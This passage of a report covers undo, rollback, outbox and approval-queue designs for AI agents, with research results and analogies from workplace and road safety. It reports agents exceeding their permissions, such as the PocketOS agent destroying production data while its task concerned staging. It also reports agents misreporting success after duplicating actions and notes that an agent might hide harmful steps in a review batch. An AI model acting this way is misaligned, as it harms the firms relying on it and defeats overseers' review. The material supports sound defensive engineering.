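None of these methods can cancel a reservation in another company's system. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed a different kind of undo, the saga. A saga divides a long task into steps *T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₙ, each of which commits separately. Each step *T*ᵢ has a compensating step *C*ᵢ that offsets its effect. If *T*ⱼ fails, the program runs the compensating steps in reverse order, from *C*ⱼ₋₁ back to *C*₁.

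Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, apply the idea to agents that book trips. Their example begins with a flight from San Francisco to Berlin, a Berlin hotel and a train to Cologne. With invented prices, a failure at the third step would go like this:

| Step | Result | Traveler's total cost so far |
|---|---|---|
| *T*₁: book the flight | Succeeds, $900 | $900 |
| *T*₂: book the hotel | Succeeds, $400 | $1,300 |
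| *T*₃: book the train | Fails, no seats left | $1,300 |
| *C*₂: cancel the hotel | Full refund | $900 |
| *C*₁: cancel the flight | Refund minus a $150 fee | $150 |

The compensations leave the traveler without a trip and $150 poorer, a state the traveler can accept but not the original one. The program doesn't run *C*₃, because the railway refused the booking and there is nothing to cancel. If the railway's server had not responded, the program would first have had to find out whether the booking existed.

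Undoing steps in reverse order matters when later steps depend on earlier ones. If an agent opens a customer account, adds a subscription and then has to undo both, it should cancel the subscription first, because it may not be able to reach the subscription once the account is gone. The order of the forward steps also matters. Booking the train first would have revealed the shortage of seats before the traveler owed a fee. Where the task allows, the steps most likely to fail should generally come near the start, and the steps hardest to compensate for should come near the end.

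Other people can see a saga's intermediate results, unlike those of a database transaction. While the agent held the hotel room, the hotel may have turned another guest away, and canceling the booking doesn't bring that guest back.

Compensating actions can fail too. The free cancellation period may have ended, or the hotel's system may be down. The program can retry, but after several failed attempts it has to hand the problem to a person, and until then the traveler may be paying for a hotel in a city they can't reach. The program also needs the details of the original booking to cancel anything. SagaLLM saves confirmation numbers, cancellation policies and deadlines outside the language model, which might lose or distort them in a long session.

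Chang and Geng's experiments show that this danger is real. In one, friends have to collect guests from an airport and run errands before a wedding. At 1 p.m., news of an accident triples travel times near the airport, and the model has to revise the schedule. DeepSeek R1's new plan had a driver leave for the airport at about 1 p.m., although the driver had already arrived there at 12:40 under the original schedule. A model that confuses past and planned actions could cancel a booking that doesn't exist, or leave a real one in place. SagaLLM keeps a log of completed actions that the model can't rewrite.

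The experiments are weaker evidence that the compensations themselves work. They covered four scheduling problems and involved no real bookings to cancel, and Chang and Geng report no success rates.

### What triggers the undo

At PocketOS, a person noticed the damage and asked for the data back. If an agent works faster than people can monitor it, software has to trigger the undo instead. How useful the undo is then depends on how accurately the software detects real damage.

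The simplest trigger for undoing a change is an error message. The sandbox in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, 2025) runs read-only commands directly and blocks commands on a list of destructive ones. Before any other command, it copies the project folder, and it restores the copy if the command returns an error. In tests, it blocked all 20 attempts to run destructive commands and restored the folder after all 20 deliberately caused failures.

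This works well for a software installation that fails halfway. It offers little protection against bad decisions, because deleting the wrong folder normally counts as a success. If the command isn't on the block list, the sandbox runs it, detects no error and discards the copy needed to undo the deletion.

Yan reports an overhead of 14.5%, but the paper's own timings put it at about 39%. An installation took 4.69 seconds without the sandbox and 6.51 seconds with it. Most of the extra 1.8 seconds were spent copying a 250-megabyte folder. At the same speed, copying a 25-gigabyte folder would take about three minutes per command. A copy-on-write snapshot would avoid most of this delay. Yan's storage system supported such snapshots, but the prototype made ordinary copies so that it would also run on other systems.

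Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, use the health of the whole system as the trigger. STRATUS is a group of agents that repair faults in cloud services without human help. One agent detects a fault, another diagnoses it and a third attempts a repair. Before and after each attempt, STRATUS calculates a severity score:

severity = *w*₁ × alerts + *w*₂ × broken service commitments + *w*₃ × unhealthy machines,

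where the weights *w* are positive numbers. A complete outage counts as infinite severity. STRATUS keeps the repair if severity is no higher afterwards than it was before. Otherwise a fourth agent undoes it.

The rule compares severity only at the start and the end, so it allows repairs that must temporarily make things worse. In one of Chen and colleagues' illustrations, the agent moves programs off a faulty machine. Severity rises from 12 to 18 during the move, then falls to 9, so STRATUS keeps the result. In another, the agent installs a faulty version of a program, and severity climbs from 15 to 24 to 30. STRATUS undoes the attempt, which returns severity to 15.

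The guarantee depends on several restrictions. Only one agent may change the system at a time, and an attempt may contain at most 20 commands. Every action must have an undo, so STRATUS rejects destructive actions that lack one or replaces them with reversible ones, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. It records each change on a stack and reverses the most recent one first, as in a saga.

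Chen and colleagues tested this on 13 repair problems in a simulated cloud, using GPT-4o:

| Version | Problems solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 | 73 seconds |
| Repeated attempts without undo | 3 of 13 | 1,222 seconds |
| Repeated attempts with undo | 9 of 13 | 812 seconds |

Retrying was almost useless when the previous attempt's changes were not undone first. The sample is small, but the difference is large. On a second set of problems, STRATUS solved 9 of 18, though in eight problems it took advantage of simulated faults that disappeared when it restarted the affected component. Restarting would not fix a wrong setting or a broken disk.

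The severity score also leaves out some kinds of harm. If an agent deleted 40,000 old bookings, the deletion might trigger no alert, break no commitment and leave every machine healthy, in which case STRATUS would keep the change. Its other agents never see the system partway through a failed repair, but customers may well notice while severity is at 30.

For data work, a rollback trigger has to depend on whether the result makes sense. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) treats each cycle of exploring data, running code and checking the result as one transaction. The system looks for error messages, has a language model criticize the result, and has a small model estimate how probable the agent's code is with and without the evidence the agent has gathered. If the evidence hardly changes the estimate, the code may not be based on it. After a failed check, the system discards the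 step's files, removes the attempt from the agent's memory and tries again.

On 104 data analysis tasks, this system scored 74.6, compared with 64.0 for Claude Code running the same model, Qwen3.5. With a stronger model, GLM-5.2, the scores were closer, at 77.4 and 74.2. In a separate test on environmental data, the system's score dropped from 90.0 to 78.3 when failed attempts stayed in the files and memory. These scores measure the quality of the answers, not how often the checks would catch a harmful change.

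Few of these ideas have a track record in ordinary use. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud reliability, found that evidence for agent rollback and similar practices came mainly from code repositories and test systems. It found only one study of agent applications in production.

### Checking for an undo before acting

STRATUS rejects any action it can't undo. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) turns that check into a separate guardrail. For each tool that changes something, a person first specifies which other tool reverses it and how completely. An exact reversal scores close to 1, a cancellation that costs a fee scores less, and an action with irreversible outside effects scores 0. Before the agent acts, POLAR looks for a sequence of steps that would undo the action and gives the sequence the score of its lowest-scoring step. It blocks the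 action if that score is below 0.80.

Kang and colleagues tested six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. They compared each model's average task score, on a scale from 0 to 1, with and without POLAR. Scores improved in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and company. On the airline tasks, the four weaker models gained between 0.11 and 0.18, while the two strongest got worse. On the retail tasks, gpt-oss-120B fell from 0.455 to 0.213. POLAR had blocked that model's attempts to process returns 150 times and exchanges 103 times, although customers are often entitled to a return.

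The gains may have little to do with reversibility. In another test on the airline tasks, Kang and colleagues had POLAR accept only exact reversals as ways to undo a change. The airline's tools provided none, so this version refused nearly every change. It still raised the score by 0.087, about as much as the full version did (0.080). A weak model may do better on these tasks when something stops it from acting. Kang and colleagues also note that the score doesn't measure prevented harm.

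Whether a change can be undone doesn't determine whether the agent has permission to make it. A customer may ask for a return that can't be reversed, and an agent may make a reversible change that nobody wanted. The reversibility check seems more useful for deciding when to ask for approval. If the agent went ahead whenever a reliable undo existed and asked only when none did, users would see far fewer prompts. POLAR has a mode that asks for confirmation, but Kang and colleagues withheld its results because their records conflicted.

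### When a restored agent repeats its mistake

Undoing a change repairs the system, but the agent that made the mistake usually keeps working. If it resumes from an earlier point with the same plan, it may well repeat the mistake.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. Restoring the agent's own state to just before the first fault would have been enough to recover in 35 runs (37%). In 56 runs (59%), the fault lay in the plan, the task description or a rule about when to stop, so a restored agent would have repeated it. In the remaining four, the error had spread to information that the agents shared.

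A separate instance of Claude annotated each run using a standard form. Wang and colleagues did not measure how far human annotators would agree, but they compared Claude's choice of the first fault with existing human labels for the step that decided the failure. The two were within one step of each other in 59% of the runs with such labels. Nobody reran the agents to see whether a restore would have helped.

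The kind of task also limits the result. Of the 95 runs, 88 were question-answering tasks, and none changed a shared system, so the 37% estimates how often going back would rescue a task, not how often it would repair damage. If one of these agents had deleted a database, restoring it would have been worthwhile even if the agent then failed at its task again.

In the 88 question-answering runs, the first fault typically occurred 18% of the way through and became visible after a median of another 67% of the run. A system that keeps only its last few checkpoints may therefore have none from before the fault. In 68 of the 95 runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the run failed, but agents acted on that evidence in only 7. When they responded to trouble, they usually changed the next action but kept the underlying false belief.

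If the agent keeps its memories when the earlier state is restored, it can still use what it learned, but some of those memories will be wrong. Suppose an agent finds that a brass key opens a door, opens it, gets stuck in the next room and returns to a checkpoint from before it found the key. The brass key still fits, but the door is closed again.

Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, designed a method that separates the two kinds of memory. A reviewer model decides whether the current attempt is worth continuing. If not, the method looks for the latest checkpoint from before the obstacle arose, to keep as much good work as possible. The agent then receives notes on how the environment behaves and why the last attempt failed, but no claims about the current state, which it has to observe again.

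On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, DeepSeek-V3 completed 67.89% of tasks without any recovery method. Rollback alone raised this to 69.37%, notes alone to 70.48%, and the two together to 76.75%. The small gain from rollback alone fits Wang and colleagues' finding that many restored agents would repeat their error.

Rolling back too readily can reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. An older method, GA-Rollback, completed 53.51% of the same tasks, considerably fewer than the model completed without recovery. It rolled back about three times per task, compared with about once for the new method. Both methods also benefited from a simulator that can be restored exactly to an earlier state, which is seldom possible with a live business system.

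### Payments repeated after a restart

The opposite problem arises when a rollback restores the agent's memory but not the outside world. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that needed information from a colleague named Alex Turner. The agent renamed its own administrator account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and waited 81 turns for a reply. Restoring the agent's memory would have ended the wait, but the account would have kept its new name.

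The mismatch can make an agent pay the same invoice twice. Suppose an agent pays a garage $1,200 for invoice 1042, and its machine then crashes. The agent restarts from a checkpoint saved before the payment, so the invoice looks unpaid and the agent pays it again. Wang and colleagues note that this can happen in current systems that save and restore agents, and that many of these systems don't record which external actions an agent has already taken.

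Software engineers usually prevent duplicate payments with an idempotency key, a label that a program attaches to a request so that the server can recognize a repeat. The first time a server receives a key, it makes the payment and stores the key with the result. If the same key arrives again, the server returns the stored result without paying again. A program that never received an answer can therefore safely resend the request with the same key.

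This relies on the program sending the same key both times. An ordinary program saves its request and repeats it exactly, but an agent's model writes the request again from scratch. The first payment might have the note "Invoice 1042" and the second "October repairs, invoice 1042". If the software calculates the key from the text of the request, the two keys differ and the agent pays the garage twice. The same happens if the model generates a random key for each attempt.

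A looser key causes the opposite error. If the software builds the key from only the recipient and the amount, a second genuine invoice for $1,200 from the same garage looks like a repeat, and the firm never pays it. Software outside the model should create the key from something that identifies the debt, such as the supplier and invoice number. Servers tend to discard old keys, so even a good key may not stop an agent restored from last month's checkpoint from paying an invoice again.

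Some actions have no invoice number to use as a key. If an agent decides to give an unhappy customer a $50 refund and is then restored to a point before that decision, it may make the decision again, and no key will connect the two refunds. The agent then needs a log of outgoing actions that survives the restore, and the software has to check the log before sending anything. The software should write each entry before it sends the request, because otherwise a crash could happen after the payment but before it is recorded. If the log contains a refund with no result, the software can check with the payment company whether it went through before trying again.

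## Emails, payments and disclosures: actions that cannot be taken back

A log of outgoing actions can stop a restarted agent from sending the same email twice, but it can't recall the first copy. Undo mechanisms restore records that a firm or its suppliers control. Once an email, payment or disclosure has reached somebody outside, the firm can only ask them to reverse or disregard it.

### Why some effects escape rollback

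Database designers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) calls actions that nobody can undo "real" and gives cash dispensers and airplane wings as examples of devices that perform them. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues) adds printers, because restoring a computer to an earlier state doesn't remove ink from the page.

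*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) defines an irreversible effect as one where the software running the agent can't restore the earlier state on its own. Sending an email and posting in a public channel qualify. So does deleting a file from another company's storage, even though that company may be able to restore it, as Railway did for PocketOS. This strict definition suits planning because a firm can't count on outside help.

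Messages are hard to take back because people act on what they read. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes a supplier that responds to an offer before the agent withdraws it. The withdrawal succeeds, but it does not undo whatever the supplier has already bought or promised. The paper also describes an agent that sends invitations naming a meeting room before another part of the same task cancels the room.

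Reversing a payment also depends on the recipient's cooperation. If an agent pays the wrong garage $1,200, the garage may return the money, or it may dispute the error or have already spent it. Disclosures are usually harder to undo. A firm can replace a leaked password so that the old one no longer works, but it has no such remedy for an employee's leaked salary or medical history. Compensating for such actions afterwards is therefore a weaker protection than preventing them, as *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) notes.

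### Four dimensions of reversibility

Many actions are only partly reversible. In *What If AI Agents Had an Undo Button on Every API?*, Michael Chen (writing as miclchen) proposes rating the 50 to 100 most common agent actions on four dimensions.

The time window is how long the action can still be undone. Google Calendar, for example, keeps deleted events in its trash for 30 days. Information leakage is what other people learn before the action is undone. A user can delete a Slack message, but colleagues who were online may already have read it. Cascading effects are further events that the action sets off. For example, a code change can start an automated process that builds and releases the code. The last dimension is the cost of reversal. An employer can withdraw a job offer, but the candidate may have resigned from their old job, and others will hear about the withdrawal.

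An action can do well on one dimension and badly on another. The Slack message can be deleted long after it is sent, but its contents start to leak within seconds. A single label such as "reversible" would hide the leak, and an agent's software might then send the message without review.

### Holding the effect back

The usual remedy is to delay the effect until a person or program has checked the action. An agent can save an email as a draft, schedule a Slack message for later or mark a calendar event as tentative. Gmail also waits up to 30 seconds before sending an email, so "undo send" cancels an email that hasn't left yet.

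Card payments also have a built-in hold. The shop first asks the customer's bank to authorize the amount, which reserves the money without moving it. The shop collects, or "captures", the money later, and until then it can cancel the authorization without having to issue a refund. An agent that may authorize payments but not capture them can prepare a sale and leave the last step to someone else.

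If a service has no such feature, a firm can use an outbox, a saved list of outgoing actions. Software between the agent and its tools adds each action to the list and carries it out only when the task commits. Gray's 1981 design worked this way. It logged real actions, performed them only after the commit, and numbered each one so that a crash wouldn't cause repeats.

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an agent booking a vacation. As in a saga, the agent books the flight, hotel and car immediately, and the software cancels them if another step fails. The confirmation email waits until the task commits, so the traveler never receives one for a canceled trip. In a test with 500 valid and 500 invalid sends, Atomix released all of the valid ones and none of the invalid ones.

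That result shows that the hold works if somebody has correctly classified email as irreversible. Mohammadi and colleagues use a separate check to judge content, so the result is not evidence that the software can recognize a badly written email.

The classification is often missing. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard that lets a tool's maker mark it as read-only or destructive, among other hints. Trofimov and Novikov examined 98,291 tools from the standard's official registry in July 2026, and 26% had no such marks. The marks also cannot show that a tool can hold an action back or report whether an action took place. A firm that wants an outbox therefore has to check its agent's tools one at a time.

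Some tasks don't allow actions to be held for later release. An agent negotiating a price, for example, has to make an offer to learn how the seller will respond. Releasing several held actions together can also go wrong. Suppose an outbox contains a payment to a garage and an email telling a driver to collect the car. If the email service fails after the payment has gone through, the driver won't know to collect the car. To rule this out, both outside services would have to support a joint commit, in which either both actions go through or neither does.

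### How Cordon checks a whole task

Holding a message makes it safer only if the check before release can spot what is wrong with it. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) argues that this often requires looking at the whole task. In its main example, an agent diagnosing an outage reads application logs, summarizes the failures, writes a note on how to fix them and drafts a Slack message for the engineers on call. Each step is reasonable, but the logs contain an API key, a type of credential, and the summary carries material from the logs into Slack.

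Cordon handles the task in three phases. In the prepare phase, the agent works normally, but Cordon writes the agent's note to a shadow copy of the files and puts the Slack message in an outbox. Cordon also records what each result came from, in this case that the summary came from the log and the message came from the summary.

In the validate phase, Cordon compares the whole record with the user's request, the agent's permissions and the firm's policy. One of its nine rules forbids any path from a secret to an outside destination that isn't authorized to receive it. A filter that searches outgoing messages for the key would miss one that the agent had encoded or split in two. Cordon can detect the violation without finding the key in the message, because its record shows that the message drew on a log containing one.

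The third phase is commit or abort. If the task passes, Cordon moves the note into the real files and sends the message. If it fails, Cordon discards the note, blocks the message and keeps a record for later inspection. Cordon can also request a person's approval for the message, which applies only to that message and destination, for a limited time.

The rule about secrets can be too cautious. A summary that says only "the payment service ran out of memory at 14:05" also comes from the log with the key in it. Taken literally, the rule would stop this harmless message unless somebody had authorized the Slack channel. But if somebody did authorize the channel, this rule would no longer stop a message that contained the key.

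### Forty-five risky tasks

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 tasks, each of which led the agent toward a harmful effect. Without protection, the agent caused the harm in all 45. Cordon stopped it every time, while adapted versions of existing defenses, such as filters, sandboxes and monitors, stopped it in 14 tasks, detected it only afterwards in 5 and missed it in 26.

Tasks took an average of 25.6 seconds without Cordon and 31.4 seconds with it when the test setup granted every approval. When the setup refused them, the average fell to 23.6 seconds because Cordon ended risky runs early. These times include the wait for approval, which was roughly 12 seconds per task when the setup granted it and would be far longer if a person checked the queue once an hour.

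On ordinary tasks, Cordon made little difference to the agent's success. The agent scored 87.5% without it and 90.0% with it on τ-bench, a set of customer service tasks. On a subset of Terminal-Bench, the agent completed every task either way.

Cordon's designers built the 45 tasks and defined what counted as a violation. A system generally does well on a test that its makers wrote around the problems they had in mind. All 45 tasks were also risky, so a system that blocked everything would have earned the same perfect score. The ordinary tasks show that Cordon doesn't block everything, but they measure completed work, not how often Cordon held a harmless message.

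The comparison with 14 of 45 is also weaker evidence against the defenses than it looks. The tasks combined nine kinds of defense with five kinds of risk, so each defense was tested alone and on only five cases. A firm that used several together would probably catch more. Only 18 of the cases, covering two of the five risks, involved data leaving the firm. The other 27 involved changes to files and mass deletions, where a good backup would also have helped. The test is decent evidence that checking a whole task reveals problems that checking single steps misses, but it can't establish a catch rate for real email.

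Cordon also protects only against effects it can observe. If a plug-in bypasses Cordon and contacts an outside service directly, the message never enters the outbox. Approval has a similar gap, because an approved operation may do more than its description suggests. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) presents a system that compares the actual changes with the approved ones before they commit. In its example, an operation on an invoice also writes to a table of notifications. The result doesn't match the approval, so the system rolls back both changes.

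### Three tiers for a recruiting agent

Checking everything an agent does would be slow, so miclchen proposes three tiers. Actions in the green tier go ahead immediately because they are cheap to reverse or change nothing. Yellow actions wait in a queue that a person or another model reviews in batches. Red actions need a person's explicit approval, one at a time. An hour's work by a recruiting agent might look like this:

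| Action | Tier | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| Read 15 emails from candidates | Green | Runs it |
| Look up interviewers' free times | Green | Runs it |
| Reply to 8 candidates | Yellow | Saves 8 Gmail drafts |
| Schedule 3 interviews | Yellow | Creates tentative events |
| Update the status of 5 candidates | Yellow | Stores the changes as pending |
| Send the hiring manager a summary on Slack | Yellow | Keeps the message in a queue |
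| Delete the file of a candidate who withdrew | Red | Blocks it until a person approves |

The reviewer receives one notice about 17 pending actions and a separate request about the deletion. They can approve the batch, reject parts of it or correct a draft before it goes out.

The example doesn't quite follow the proposal's rules, which put messages to people outside the organization in the red tier. Candidates are outsiders, so all eight replies should need individual approval. That would leave nine actions in the batch and nine separate requests, which is much closer to the constant prompting the tiers are meant to avoid. A sensible compromise might be to batch routine replies and ask separately about any that mention pay or make an offer.

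The green tier isn't entirely safe either. A web search reveals to the search company what the firm is interested in. An agent that has read a candidate's expected salary could put it in the description of a calendar invitation, where the interviewers would see it.

### What the wait costs

A hold takes up reviewers' time. miclchen estimates three to five minutes for the recruiting batch, or about 11 to 18 seconds per action. In that time a reviewer can notice a rude reply or a wrong name, but can't open a candidate's file and check that the email gives the right interview date. The estimate also assumes a well-designed screen and an attentive reviewer, and approval fatigue makes that attention doubtful after many batches.

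A reviewer who checks actions one at a time can also miss harm that comes from several actions combined. Three Slack messages might each look harmless but together reveal that the firm is about to close an office. An agent trying to get something past a reviewer could also hide it in a large batch of routine actions.

The second drawback is delay. A reply that the agent writes at 2 p.m. may go out at 3 p.m., which hardly matters for an interview next week but matters a lot during an outage. Sharma (2026), in *FinalityBench*, measured how waiting affects a simulated shop. A payment capture can still fail after the shop submits it, so an agent that ships immediately may lose the goods, while one that waits may miss the delivery deadline.

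A simple program that shipped at the first sign of payment handled 65.7% of orders correctly. Another program, which took no irreversible action until an authoritative check reported the payment's final outcome, handled 85.4% correctly. Almost all its remaining losses came from orders whose payments were still undecided at the deadline, on which it lost an average of $245 each.

Waiting is not always better in such cases. In Sharma's simulation, goods cost the shop 60% of their price. Ignoring fees, shipping a $100 order gains $40 if the payment settles and loses $60 if it fails. So at the deadline, shipping is profitable on average if the payment has more than a 60% chance of settling.

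The third drawback is that the agent may be wrong about what has happened. If it thinks it has sent an email that is still in the queue, it may write a follow-up that refers to that email. The reviewer may then approve the two emails in the wrong order, or approve the follow-up and reject the original.

Experiments with slow networks suggest that an agent might resend an email that is being held for review. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine models on simulated services. In some runs, a request timed out but was still on its way. The strongest models usually checked whether it had taken effect, found nothing and sent it again, so the action happened twice in 56% of these runs. Across all the faults in the study, agents reported success in 90% of the runs where they had duplicated something. The study did not include a review queue, but an agent that searches the Sent folder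 for a held email will also find nothing.

It helps to tell the agent truthfully whether its action has happened. Atomix, for example, tells the agent that its email is queued rather than sent. The system described in *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) also gives the agent a reference number for the pending approval and later reports the decision, with the reviewer's reasons if the request was refused. The agent can do other work in the meantime, but it has to keep track of which later steps depend on the approval, and it is safest to hold those steps too. For example, if the reply confirming an interview is awaiting approval, the message telling the interviewer that the candidate has accepted should also wait. Idempotency keys reduce the risk of duplicates. In Li's tests, offering them for every request cut the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%.

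### Somebody still has to judge the message

An approval queue has one clear advantage over a recovery window. If nobody looks at a soft-deleted database for 48 hours, the loss becomes permanent. If nobody looks at a queued email, it stays unsent. (A timed hold such as Gmail's lacks this advantage, because the email goes out unless somebody stops it.)

However, missing data tends to reveal itself when a customer complains or a program stops working. An unsent email with the wrong salary in it causes no symptoms. The error comes to light only if a person or a program examines the email and recognizes it, so the benefit of the hold depends on the quality of that examination. Let *p* be the chance that an email is harmful, *C* the cost if it goes out, *d* the share of harmful emails that reviewers catch, and *h* the cost of holding and reviewing one email. The hold pays for itself on average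 if

*p* × *d* × *C* > *h*.

Suppose one email in 500 would cost the firm $1,000, reviewers catch 80% of these emails, and each review takes 15 seconds and costs 20 cents. Holding every email for review then saves an average of $1.60 per email, eight times what the review costs. If a better model reduces the rate to one in 50,000, the saving drops to 1.6 cents, less than the review costs, and the firm should hold only emails that could do unusual damage. If reviewers approve everything without reading it, they catch nothing and the hold only adds delay.

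Holding an email in a queue before sending it changes the environment, but the purpose is to allow time for restrictions on the agent to work. The delay helps the reviewer, because the queue shows the finished email, its recipient and the rest of the task. To check the email, the reviewer still needs to know what salary the hiring manager agreed to.

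## What safety engineering shows about changing conditions and changing behaviour

Factories, hospitals and road authorities faced a similar choice long before software companies did. They can train people to avoid a mistake, or change the surroundings so that the mistake is harder to make or does less harm. Researchers have counted the injuries that followed each approach, but they studied drivers, nurses and builders, so the results apply to AI agents only by analogy.

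### The hierarchy of controls

*Hierarchy of Controls*, a guide from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), ranks five ways to deal with a hazard, from most to least preferred. Elimination removes the hazard, and substitution replaces it with something less dangerous. Engineering controls, such as a guard on a saw, keep the hazard away from the worker. Administrative controls are rules, training and warnings. Personal protective equipment, such as a hard hat, comes last.

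ISO 12100, the international standard on machine safety, has a shorter list with the same logic. A designer should first remove hazards through the design itself, then fit guards, and use warnings and manuals only for the risk that remains.

The British chemical engineer Trevor Kletz applied similar thinking to whole plants after an explosion at a chemical works in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people in 1974. Kletz argued that companies should keep less dangerous material on site instead of adding more protective equipment around it. His slogan was "what you don't have, can't leak". Engineers call this approach inherently safer design. It can also mean using a safer substance, storing it at a lower temperature or pressure, or simplifying the plant so that operators have fewer chances to make mistakes. A rough software equivalent of keeping less material on site is letting an agent change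 only the 200 bookings it has to correct.

### A dropped production database

Hillel Wayne, in *The Hierarchy of Controls (or how to stop devs from dropping prod)*, applies the ranking to an accident of his own. As a junior developer, he had two command windows open side by side, one connected to production and the other to his own machine. He typed a command into the wrong one, dropped the production database and then learned how to restore it from a backup. These are some of the measures he considers:

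| Level | In a workplace | For the database |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Stop working at height | Have no production database |
| Substitution | Use a less toxic pesticide | Connect the window to a read replica |
| Engineering control | Fit a guard to a saw | Set permissions that block the command |
| Administrative control | Train the workers | Tell junior staff to stay out of production |
| Protective equipment | Wear a hard hat | Give production windows a red background |

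A company can't do without its database, but Wayne finds elimination useful as a way to ask whether a dangerous thing is necessary. Often an agent doesn't need it. The agent at PocketOS was working in staging, and its task didn't require access to production.

Wayne separates the next two levels with a rule of thumb he admits is imperfect. An engineering control can fail, for example if somebody sets the permissions incorrectly, while a substitution such as a read replica can't fail that way.

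Administrative controls rank below engineering controls because a tired or hurried person tends to skip a rule that takes effort to follow, but to leave in place a guard that takes effort to remove. Software teams can often turn a rule into an engineering control. Wayne's former team had a rule against releasing new versions at busy times, so it added a check that stopped the release script from running during those hours unless someone overrode it with the "--force" option.

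By the same reasoning, the written rules at PocketOS were administrative controls, and a token limited to staging would have been an engineering control. Railway's 48-hour recovery window doesn't fit any level of the hierarchy. Wayne points out that the hierarchy covers only the prevention of injuries, so it leaves out backups, even though a backup saved his company's data. The omission makes sense in a factory, because a backup can't undo an injury.

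An older list from injury research does include recovery. In the early 1970s, William Haddon, a physician who led the first US federal road safety agency, described ten strategies for reducing harm. The first is to avoid creating the hazard, and later ones include reducing its amount, preventing its release and putting a barrier between it and the people at risk. The last two are to limit damage that has begun and to repair it afterwards. Haddon thought larger hazards usually called for measures nearer the start of the list, but he did not treat the order as a fixed ranking. Undo mechanisms for agents belong at the end of the list, and they restore data far better than most treatment restores injured people.

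### Evidence for the ranking

NIOSH says the order reflects "general effectiveness", but on an older page it called the upper levels only "potentially more effective". The ranking could therefore be an empirical finding or a design rule for what engineers should try first.

The broadest test is *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022), a systematic review of 100 studies published up to 2015. It found that engineering controls reduced injuries more than other approaches did, particularly where workers didn't have to decide whether to use them. Nurses don't have to decide whether to use retractable syringes if the hospital removes all the old ones, but a nurse in a hurry can still move a patient by hand instead of using a mechanical lift. Safety training had no effect on injury rates unless the employer changed something else as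 well.

This is good support for the ranking, but the review could not test it level by level. Only 16 of the 100 studies were randomized trials, and about a third were of high quality. The studies differed too much to pool the results for every type of measure. The comparison was also somewhat unfair to training, because many training programs aimed to reduce all injuries at once, whereas an engineering control usually targets one known hazard.

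Liberati, Peerally and Dixon-Woods (2017), in *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward*, doubt that the hierarchy suits hospitals. They examined 42 safety measures planned by teams at four British hospitals and classified 35 as administrative controls, 6 as engineering controls and 1 as a substitution. The administrative controls included a poster naming the month's best performers, extra senior nurses and a cart holding all the equipment for treating sepsis. All three count as weak in the hierarchy, although the cart changes the environment and the poster only encourages staff.

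Liberati and colleagues argue that a measure's success depends on how well it fits the hazard and how well people carry it out. If staff make errors because they don't know a procedure, teaching it may help more than new equipment. They didn't evaluate whether any of the 42 measures worked, so their study can't show that the ranking is wrong on average. It does show that the labels can leave out a lot about a measure. They are also hard to apply consistently, since two researchers working independently gave the same label to only 36 of the 42.

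The hierarchy of controls is therefore best treated as a design rule with fairly good evidence behind it. Engineers can use it to decide where to look first, but a poorly designed machine guard can still do less good than an effective training course.

Cost also affects the order. Southern Utah University's *Hierarchy of Controls* notes that removing or replacing a hazard may be cheap while a process is still being designed but can require major changes once it is running.

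### Cable barriers on Swedish roads

Sweden's median barriers closely resemble redesigning an agent's environment, because drivers can still make the same mistakes but the barriers change the result. In the 1990s Sweden had about 3,700 kilometers of wide roads, mostly with one lane each way and only paint between them. According to *Evaluation of 2+1 roads with cable barriers* (Carlsson, 2009), these roads had almost 100 deaths a year, nearly a quarter of the total on the national network.

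From 1998 the road authority rebuilt many of them as "2+1" roads. These have three lanes, and the middle one alternates between directions so that drivers can overtake. A barrier, often of steel cable, separates the two directions. Better overtaking alone would not have solved the problem, because only 10% to 15% of Swedish head-on crashes happen during overtaking, according to *Road safety measures on Swedish roads* (Löfqvist, 2019). Typically, a car drifts across the center line for some other reason.

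*Results*, Anna Vadeby's presentation on Swedish safety measures, reports that deaths fell by 77%. The number of crashes that injured somebody hardly changed, and cars hit the barrier fairly often. So drivers kept making mistakes, but a mistake was much less likely to kill them. In terms of expected loss, the barrier left *p* roughly unchanged and greatly reduced *C*.

Sweden also built some 2+1 roads with painted lines instead of a barrier. A painted line depends on drivers to stay behind it, as a written rule depends on an agent to follow it. Comparing the two kinds of road helps separate the effect of the barrier from that of the new layout. *The Swedish 2+1 with wire rope median*, a case study by the road safety charity iRAP, gives Carlsson's figures for roads with a 90 km/h limit. Compared with ordinary roads of the same width, the rate of deaths and serious injuries was 31% lower with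 paint and 63% lower with a barrier.

Nobody assigned the roads to paint or barriers at random, so other differences between them could explain part of the gap. Regression to the mean could also explain part of the before-and-after improvement, because a stretch with an unusually bad record tends to improve even if nobody touches it. The Swedish Transport Administration (Trafikverket) reports in *Median Barriers* that the first barrier went up on a stretch with many fatal accidents. A later study of narrower 2+1 roads corrected for this effect and got very similar results. Deaths and serious injuries there fell by 50%, and crashes with any injury by 21%. The size of the barriers' effect is somewhat uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain all of it.

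These barriers are part of a Swedish policy called Vision Zero. According to *Visualization and Analysis of Global Vision Zero Studies*, the policy starts from the idea that road users will make mistakes and the road has to tolerate them. Microsoft's engineers reached much the same view of their cloud agent.

### Safer needles and better training

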